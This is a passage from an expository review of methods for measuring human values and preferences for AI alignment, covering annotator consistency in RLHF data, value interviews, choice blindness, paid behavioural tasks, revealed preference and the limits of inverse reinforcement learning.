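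Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights inferred from their choices and found, to their surprise, that the gap was larger for people with stable answers. These people relied on few features but said that more had mattered. For example, someone might decide almost entirely by years of life gained but still rate dependents and waiting time as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who answer consistently also describe themselves accurately.

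### Four kinds of annotation

The annotators who compare AI responses for RLHF also change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, but it fits the kidney results. Some of the changes were from a preference to "about the same", which annotators could also choose.

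Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what kind of response they have before they train on it. They distinguish four kinds and give examples from PRISM, in which users scored AI responses.

| Kind of response | Scores one annotator gave the same reply | Main check | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | Repeat the item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
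| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | Reword the item | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Change the order and look for illogical scores | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | Compare answers over time, across wordings and on related items | Train on it |

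The researchers found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These numbers don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. The classification also depended on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so they were likely to class greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, as they did in all 18 such cases. PRISM users score several replies side by side at the start of a conversation, so they might score the same greeting differently depending on the quality of the replies beside it.

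### Similar prompts are not identical prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two ratings for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another version of the request.

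That person probably did respond to the wording, but the paired questions are not always equivalent enough to support the argument. In one pair, one version asked how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asked for "detailed steps" without that assurance. An annotator could reasonably rate the second as more harmful. In another pair, about self-injury, the researchers themselves treated stated good intentions as a reason for a lower harm rating.

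The finding that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts rests on a different measure of consistency from these pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy, and calculated the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. They took a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and a ratio near 0 as a sign of stable ones.

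Suppose five prompts about privacy range from how schools record grades to how to find a stranger's home address. Farah rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a variance of 800. Gus rates all five 80, so his variance is zero. If the expected variance is 800 for both, Farah's ratio is 1 and Gus's is 0. The filter would remove Farah, who distinguished between the prompts, and keep Gus, who may have satisficed like the respondents who gave every quality in a child the same rating.

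The filter also tends to keep strict annotators. Those with lower ratios gave higher harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes people more permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything in a serious theme close to 100 has little room to vary, so strictness could produce a low ratio. The 13.2-point effect on average ratings is the gap between annotators below and above the median ratio, so removing the upper half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

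Some verdicts would change whichever annotators the researchers removed. When they simulated panels of five, the majority changed for 17 prompts if they drew only from annotators with low ratios, and for 11 if they drew only from those with high ratios. Where opinion is nearly even, a different panel can easily reach a different verdict. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how much of the 18.6% comes from this.

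*PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, interprets the disagreement differently. It reports that models which took account of individual annotators predicted ratings better than models of a consensus, so at least some of the differences between people are systematic. An annotator who gives lenient ratings may be applying a consistently lenient standard. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way would produce a better reward model.

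Their proposal to repeat some items is better supported than their filter. They suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 project. If Farah gave the same five ratings again a week later, the developer would know to keep her.

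## Interviews

An interviewer can ask Farah why she rates a request for a stranger's address so harshly, whereas repeating the rating questions would only show whether her ratings are steady. Researchers who study values this way often use semi-structured interviews, in which everyone gets the same main questions and the interviewer adds follow-ups based on their answers. If Farah says the request "feels wrong", the interviewer can ask what would make it acceptable, and may learn that she would help a court official who has papers to deliver.

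In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) gave their interviewers the typical instructions to ask one question at a time, probe for detail, and avoid judging or leading the respondent. Their questions began with a particular experience, moved on to feelings and ended with general reflections. This order suits people who struggle to state their values without an example. Follow-up questions are also a weakness. If an interviewer asks only some people about fairness, the researcher can't tell whether the others didn't mention it because they don't care about it or because they weren't asked.

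### Coding the transcripts

Researchers compare interviews by coding the transcripts, which means labelling passages. Some labels record what the person said, such as "mentions waiting time", while others interpret it, such as "treats the waiting list as a queue". Two people often label the same passages independently to check how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

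κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Hana and Ivan each read 100 passages and mark those that appeal to fairness, then mark those that are on topic.

| | Appeals to fairness | On topic |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it | 25 | 92 |
| Only Hana marks it | 15 | 3 |
| Only Ivan marks it | 5 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 55 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 54% | 90.5% |
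| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Hana marks 40% of the passages as appeals to fairness and Ivan marks 30%. If they had marked passages at random at those rates, both would have marked 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the passages and neither would have marked 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so chance agreement is 54%. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57. They agree more often on whether a passage is on topic, but kappa is lower for that judgement because nearly every passage is on topic, so chance agreement is already high.

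Guven and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their two coders gave exactly the same relevance score to 93% of answers, but weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.41. For specificity, their scores matched exactly for only 53% of answers, yet kappa was higher, at 0.63. Even a high kappa is evidence of reliability, not validity, because both coders could misread a remark in the same way.

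### Who should get the kidney

The kidney studies counted people's choices and how often those choices changed. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to explain such choices. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs, giving their reasons as they went.

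The researchers tailored the first pair to each participant. The two patients differed only in two features that the participant had called relevant, and each patient had the advantage in one. The other two pairs came from the earlier research, where many people had changed their answers. Participants again disagreed about them, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

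Ten participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. One thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others gave weight to time on the waiting list only once it reached five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Some ignored small differences, and two considered a patient's children only if the patient or the children were young.

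Researchers often model such choices with a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose Jonas treats having any dependents as worth 10 extra years of life, however many there are, and a linear model fitted to his choices gives each dependent a value of 5 years. The model then gets both of these choices wrong:

| Patient A | Patient B | Jonas chooses | Model predicts |
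|---|---|---|---|
| One dependent | No dependents, gains 7 more years | A (10 is more than 7) | B (5 is less than 7) |
| Two dependents | One dependent, gains 3 more years | B (0 is less than 3) | A (5 is more than 3) |

A model with a separate term for having any dependents would fix this. Given enough data on people's choices, it could learn the rule without an interview. But someone has to think of adding the term, and interviews are a good way to find out which terms to add.

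Reasons are harder to infer from choices. Some participants gave weight to waiting time because it showed urgency, others because it meant years of suffering, and others because they thought people who have waited longest should go first. All three reasons could produce the same weight, but they would lead to different decisions if a doctor reported that a patient who had just joined the list was about to die.

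Four participants changed their minds while talking. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then found it relevant as a sign of quality of life. A model that fits one set of weights to all of a person's answers would average the old view with the new one. Six participants doubted their decisions, which the choice data don't show. Some participants said more information about the patients might change their answer.

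These counts show that such reasoning occurs, but not how common it is. Four people out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 6% to 44%. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently and used their differences to deepen the interpretation. They were not aiming for identical codes, so their coding can't show how closely another team's counts would match theirs.

At the end, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide and asked how well each one fitted. Many picked the linear model, in which a person weights the features and adds them up. Yet no participant gave precise weights in the follow-up discussions, and many who picked this model had just reasoned with thresholds. The researchers found the reasons people gave for particular choices more informative than these general descriptions. Some participants had also confused how they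 decided with the policy they would recommend.

### Reasons that people get wrong

A more serious doubt is whether people know their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one furthest to the right and only 12% the one furthest to the left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

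In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then named a detergent. Pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" raised the share who gave answers like Tide from 10% to 20%. When asked why they gave those answers, the students rarely mentioned the words. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about an experiment guessed the influences on behaviour about as well as the participants did. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about what makes people do things, rather than by observing their own thinking.

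Newell and Shanks argue in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that researchers in the stockings experiment asked shoppers about the wrong cause. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than their current favourite, position affected their choice only through those comparisons. A shopper who denied choosing by position would then be telling the truth. The objection weakens the best-known example but doesn't explain why so few students thought of the word pairs.

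Research on choice blindness provides stronger evidence, because the experimenters know that the explanation can't be right. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and 26% counting those they reported later. One praised the woman's earrings, though the woman they had actually chosen wore none. Explanations of swapped photographs were about as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices, so an interviewer would have had trouble telling them apart.

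People sometimes defend moral opinions opposite to the ones they first gave. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper questionnaire with 12 moral statements. As participants turned the pages, a hidden patch of glue replaced two of the statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

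For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and several colleagues secretly altered people's answers during a Swedish election campaign. The answers were on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, and the changes moved each person's total into the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the altered total as their own.

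Some of these people may have trusted the paper more than their memory, or assumed they had misread the question. Asking people for reasons can also change their views. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues altered the political answers of 140 people, who corrected only half of the changes. A week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for them. Asking someone to justify a weak opinion in an interview may therefore strengthen it.

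### What a mistaken explanation can still show

People can be wrong about what caused a choice but right about what they value. A shopper who says she picked the stockings because they were softer may be wrong, since all four pairs were identical, but she probably does want soft stockings. If she learned that position had affected her choice, she would be unlikely to ask an assistant to buy the pair on the right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted a version of this point, since they thought people knew more about their own evaluations and plans than an observer could, even if they did not know how they had arrived at them.

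The moral version of choice blindness makes this reply harder to defend, because those participants seemed to misreport the opinion itself. Still, someone who opposes mass surveillance can value privacy and safety from terrorism. When the altered questionnaire leads them to argue for surveillance, they may be describing a value they really hold, even if it did not decide their original answer. Interviews are therefore better evidence of which considerations matter to a person than of how the person balances them. When a participant in the kidney interviews says that dependents matter, a developer can reasonably include dependents in a model, but should use choices to estimate how much they matter.

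### From a slogan to the value behind it

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview designed to get past people's first answers. The paper defines a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, provided these matter for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open, which is only a practical concern, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which expresses a value.

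A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Participants picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer could ask what the rule protects, when they had lived by that value, or whom they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. The interviewer then wrote a "values card" with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit.

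The cards can distinguish values that share a name, as the open answers about truthfulness did. One card about honesty covers the strength of the evidence, another covers how the listener might misunderstand, and a third covers whether the words feel true to the speaker.

Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. People who began with ideological statements were as likely as others to say their values expressed what they cared about. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview had not forced a different view on them. This is weak evidence because people readily endorse positions they never took, an effect known as choice blindness. A better test would be to give some participants a card written for someone else and count how many reject it.

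The method may also hide real disagreement. The question was how a chatbot should advise a girl in distress. People who disagree about abortion may well agree that it should listen to her and help her find someone wise to talk to. Someone who thinks abortion is murder might accept a card that says this and still hold, as a value, that the fetus's life must be protected.

### Interviews with 81,000 people

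Chatbots can interview far more people than human researchers can. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, invited people with Claude accounts to a text interview with a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries took part within a week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against what they valued. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

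Claude also coded the transcripts. It gave each person one main hope and as many concerns as they had raised. The most common were:

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Declining ability to think | 16.3% |

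Many people first talked about productivity, then mentioned something else when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. A worker in Colombia was glad that finishing tasks faster had left time to cook with their mother. But asking about the hope behind an answer also suggests that the first answer wasn't deep enough, so some people may have supplied a nobler one. The percentages also depend on the coding rule, because each person was counted under only one hope, even if they wanted both to work faster and to see more of their family.

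The participants are not typical of the public, because they already used Claude and were willing to talk to it about AI. As with any opt-in poll, a large sample doesn't correct for this. Claude rated 67% of participants as positive about AI overall, and at least 60% in every country. In the five American surveys that Roser compared, positive answers ranged from 9% to 42%. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* adds that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study, so some people may have softened their criticism.

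Anthropic also reports that hopes and fears tend to occur in the same person. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. The interviewer had asked about hopes first and then about developments that would go against them, which could have created such pairs. Anthropic replies that question order would have affected every topic about equally, whereas the ratio varied from 1.6 to 3.0. However, the effect of question order could still vary by topic, because some hopes bring an obvious danger to mind more readily than others.

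### AI and human interviewers compared

Before the large study, Anthropic (2025) tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. Nearly all were satisfied, and 97% said the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), which reports a smaller trial with 66 submissions, cautions that participants' approval is weak evidence of the quality of the data. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of the professionals said they mainly used AI to work with them rather than to do tasks for them, while only 47% of tasks in records of Claude use were classed that way. This difference doesn't show that anyone misdescribed their habits, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a share of tasks from a different group of users.

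Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert person or a small language model. Both kinds of interviewer worked from the same questions about times when the students had needed help with their studies. In the 41 interviews analysed, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were.

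With so few students, however, the true difference in specificity could be as large as three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, and the researchers had to discard the AI's first four interviews because it malfunctioned. The human interviewers also had to work by text chat, without tone of voice or facial expression, which might help them more when the subject is painful. The result supports using AI for short factual interviews, but it doesn't show whether a human interviewer would learn more from someone who has to explain a moral choice.

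### How much a two-hour interview carries

Researchers can measure how much an interview reveals about a person by testing how well a reader of the transcript predicts that person's other answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used a language model as the reader. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, covering their life stories and their views on society. In a pilot, its transcripts had been as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and repeated all of these two weeks later.

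For the current version of the study, the researchers gave each transcript to Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer as that person would. They removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview.

| How the survey answers were predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
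| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats a more impressive figure from an earlier version of the research, in which the models matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. The same calculation on the current results gives 69.4 / 79.5 = 87%. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75% on this measure without using any information about the person. A more informative measure is the share of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency that the interview closes, which is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or half.

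Much of this information could be collected in less than two hours. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so the model was relying mostly on what people said rather than how they said it. Interviewees directly answered about one survey question in ten and said enough for the answer to be inferred in about four in ten. A model can infer, for example, that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, so some of the accuracy comes from facts about people's circumstances rather than their values.

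The interviews did not help the model predict what people did in games with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Guessing the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

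The fault may lie partly with the model, which tended to make more selfishly rational choices than people do. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model on other participants' actual choices. Its error was 0.24 with the interviews and survey answers and 0.25 with demographic facts alone, but it achieved this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone, so it too failed to tell generous players from selfish ones using the two-hour interviews.

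## Behavioural experiments and everyday choices

Two hours of interview did not help a model tell generous players from selfish ones, so researchers who want to know what people do with real money usually have to watch them. Looking kind in a paid experiment costs people money, which it doesn't in a questionnaire. Experimental tasks also give everyone the same options, whereas in everyday life a person without a car has no chance to drive recklessly. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* adds that tasks depend less than questionnaires on how well people know themselves and how they want to appear.

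A paid choice doesn't show why the person made it, though. If Kira gives a stranger half of her £10, she may care about the stranger, believe in equal shares, or suspect that the experimenter will think badly of her if she keeps it all.

### When purchases contradict each other

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying preferences through purchases alone. The theory's basic test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they must never buy B when they can afford A.

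Suppose Kira has £10 a week for apples and bread. Basket A holds two apples and four loaves, and basket B holds four apples and two loaves.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Cost of A | Cost of B | Kira buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | £10 | £8 | A |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | £8 | £10 | B |

Kira could afford both baskets in both weeks, so her first purchase reveals a preference for A and her second reveals a preference for B. These choices violate the axiom. If A had cost £12 in the second week, she could not have afforded it, and buying B would not have been a violation.

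A stronger version of the axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases contains no such cycles, allowing for ties, it is consistent with always maximising a single utility function. But passing this test is weak evidence about a person's values, because a smoker who wants to quit but buys a packet every evening can pass it.

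People can also fail the test for good reasons. The axiom assumes that Kira's tastes stay the same, but she may have had bread left over from the first week, or guests who liked apples. The economist Amartya Sen gave a subtler case in 1993. A polite dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, without any change of taste or manners. The contradiction disappears if the observer describes the option the guest refused as "taking the last apple", but only someone who knows about the guest's manners would think to do that.

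### Three standard tasks

Researchers usually measure willingness to take risks with lottery choices. In a well-known list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose ten times between a safer bet that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both bets and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays out on it. From the 50% row onwards, the riskier bet is worth more on average ($1.98 against $1.80 in that row). Economists call someone risk averse if they stay with the safer bet until the 70% row, because they accept a lower average payout to avoid the risk of getting only $0.10.

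In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with an anonymous partner, who has no say. Researchers take the amount given as a measure of altruism or fairness, because a purely selfish player would keep everything. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined many such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

However, the size of the gift depends on details that have little to do with how much the money would help the partner. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed Engel's data in 2014 and found that people gave less if the rules also let them take money from the partner. In other experiments, hiding each dictator's decision even from the experimenter cut giving by about half. Charness and Gneezy found in 2006 that telling players each other's family names raised giving from 18% to 27%. The game therefore partly measures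 what people think the situation calls for, or how they want others to see them.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. *Economic and social values in the brain* treats both players' behaviour as a possible measure of fairness preferences, but the proposer's offer is harder to interpret. Suppose Kira has £10 and thinks a responder has a 40% chance of accepting £2 and a 95% chance of accepting £4. Offering £2 would earn her 0.4 × 8 = £3.20 on average, and offering £4 would earn her 0.95 × 6 = £5.70, so she would offer £4 even if she cared only about money. Researchers can check whether this explains her offer by having her also play the dictator game, where the other player can't reject the split. A responder who turns down £2 gives up money whatever the proposer does next, so selfishness can't easily explain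 that choice.

### Do risk tasks agree with one another?

If paid tasks measure a person's attitude to risk, someone who takes more risks than others in one task should also do so in another. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Each spent a day completing 39 measures of risk taking. Some asked about attitudes, such as whether people saw themselves as risk takers, and others about activities such as smoking and gambling. Eight were behavioural tasks, seven of them paid. In one, participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated everything.

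In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures of risk taking from long-running studies with 579,114 respondents. They estimated the measures' reliability with a model that separates random error from real change over time.

| Kind of measure | Agreement with others of its kind, Frey | Retest after six months, Frey | Agreement with others of its kind, Bagaïni | Reliability, Bagaïni |
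|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about attitudes to risk | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All these figures are averages. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives the usual benchmarks as a correlation of at least 0.5 between measures of the same thing and about 0.8 between repeats of the same measure. The questionnaires fall short of both, but the tasks do worse in every comparison. The second study is less directly about paid choices because it also included tasks with imaginary money. It found wide differences within the other categories too, with a reliability of 0.91 for reports of smoking but only 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour.

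Random error can't explain most of the disagreement between tasks. Correcting for unreliability, as with Wicker's correlations between attitudes and actions, raises the average correlation between tasks in the first study from 0.08 to only about 0.17 (0.08 / 0.46). Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at six of the paid tasks, using the same 1,507 people. They classed people as risk seeking if they took more risks than someone who cared only about the average payout. No one was risk seeking in the balloon task, but 79% were in a task that involved turning over cards. Only 13% of people were classed the same way in all six tasks, and shuffling the results at random would have produced 9%. Correlations between people's rankings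 in different tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34.

Pedroni and colleagues fitted a model of choice to three of the tasks to test whether they look inconsistent only because they present risk differently. They found that the weight people gave to losses relative to gains also changed from task to task. The typical participant gave losses about 1.4 and 1.6 times as much weight as gains in two of the tasks, but less than half as much weight as gains in the card task. The researchers suspect that people construct a preference during each task, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought their students did with bets.

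The tasks may also measure different abilities. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that people with better numeracy and working memory described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. In behavioural tasks, the relation averaged zero but varied widely, depending on how each task laid out its choices. Frey and colleagues raise another possibility, that the payments were too small to engage people, but the questionnaires produced more consistent answers without any payment.

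Some of that consistency may come from a shared bias. A person who likes to seem bold can claim to be bold in every questionnaire, and the data on smoking and gambling were also self-reported. But Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsivity in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. The questionnaires therefore probably measure more than how people like to present themselves.

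Research on self-control has found a similar gap. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, average retest reliability was 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. Some tasks were much more reliable, including those in which people chose between money now and more money later, so a developer would need to check each task separately.

### How a strong effect can rank people badly

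Psychologists designed many tasks to show how people in general behave, and such tasks can be poor at comparing individuals. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word, and almost everyone is slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, mention a project in which every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeded. Yet according to *Reliability and statistical power*, people's scores often have low retest reliability.

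Hedge and colleagues explain why with the formula for reliability:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

Suppose two tasks each slow people down by 100 milliseconds on average, with an error variance of 400 and no general change between sessions.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's true scores | 10 ms | 40 ms |
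| Variance between people | 100 | 1,600 |
| Reliability | 100 / 500 = 0.2 | 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8 |
| Average effect with 25 people, in standard errors | 22 | 11 |

Because people differ so little on the first task, it is better for proving that the effect exists but worse for ranking them. Even a small error can move someone from near the top to near the bottom.

If nearly all responders in an ultimatum game rejected an offer of one penny out of £10, the experiment would be good evidence that people dislike insulting offers, but it couldn't show who cares most about fairness. Offers that some people accept and others reject would distinguish between responders better.

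Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of the Stroop task and similar tests that rank people reliably in under 100 trials. Unreliable tasks also make differences between groups harder to detect, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out. At a reliability of 0.46, a true difference of half a standard deviation between two groups would appear as about 0.34 standard deviations (0.5 × √0.46), and researchers would need roughly twice as many people to detect it.

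### From the laboratory to ordinary conduct

Even a reliable task is of limited use to a developer if people behave differently outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, had the same people play several games and then face situations in the field that called for helping or sharing. Their choices in the games explained very little of their behaviour in the field. *Variability in repeated economic games* gives the correlation between the two as 0.03 in this experiment and 0.14 across the earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez combined.

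However, the games do measure some real differences between people. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* cites studies in which people's generosity was correlated across games and over time. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) used data from 22 studies and found that decisions in games corresponded to people's descriptions of their own behaviour. The connection was strongest for helping and weakest for punishing others.

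These results can both be right. A single act in the field depends on the person's mood, whether they are in a hurry and who is asking, so even a perfect measure of generosity would predict it imperfectly. But a correlation of 0.03 is too low for an assistant to learn much about its user from one game, even if the game's results agree with self-reports.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even a complete and accurate record of someone's choices would not settle what they value. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when another option would leave them better off. If Kira gives money to a stranger because she believes in equal shares, an observer might wrongly conclude that she enjoys giving.

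The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that choices depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't reveal that he prefers death to a life with her. Hausman disagrees with Sen about the word "preference". Hausman uses it to cover everything that matters to a person in comparing the options, including moral commitments. On either view, an observer needs to know what the chooser believed.

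The problem is especially important for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system uses a person's behaviour to infer their reward function, a score for how much they want each outcome. People make mistakes, so the system also needs a theory of how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this the planner, and proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward function.

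Suppose Leo always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Leo's reward | Leo's planner | What Leo chooses | What an assistant should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Tea | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Tea | Coffee |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Tea | Either |

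The second explanation is the first with both parts reversed. In general, if a planner p turns a reward function R into some behaviour, a planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite will turn −R into the same behaviour, because (−p)(−R) = p(R). Someone who maximises R and someone who minimises −R act alike in every situation, so watching Leo for longer, or in more cafés, wouldn't show which explanation is right.

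When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Reversing both parts adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the absurd explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. The third kind of explanation is among the simplest, because it describes only what Leo does.

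These results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe many biases in detail.

### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

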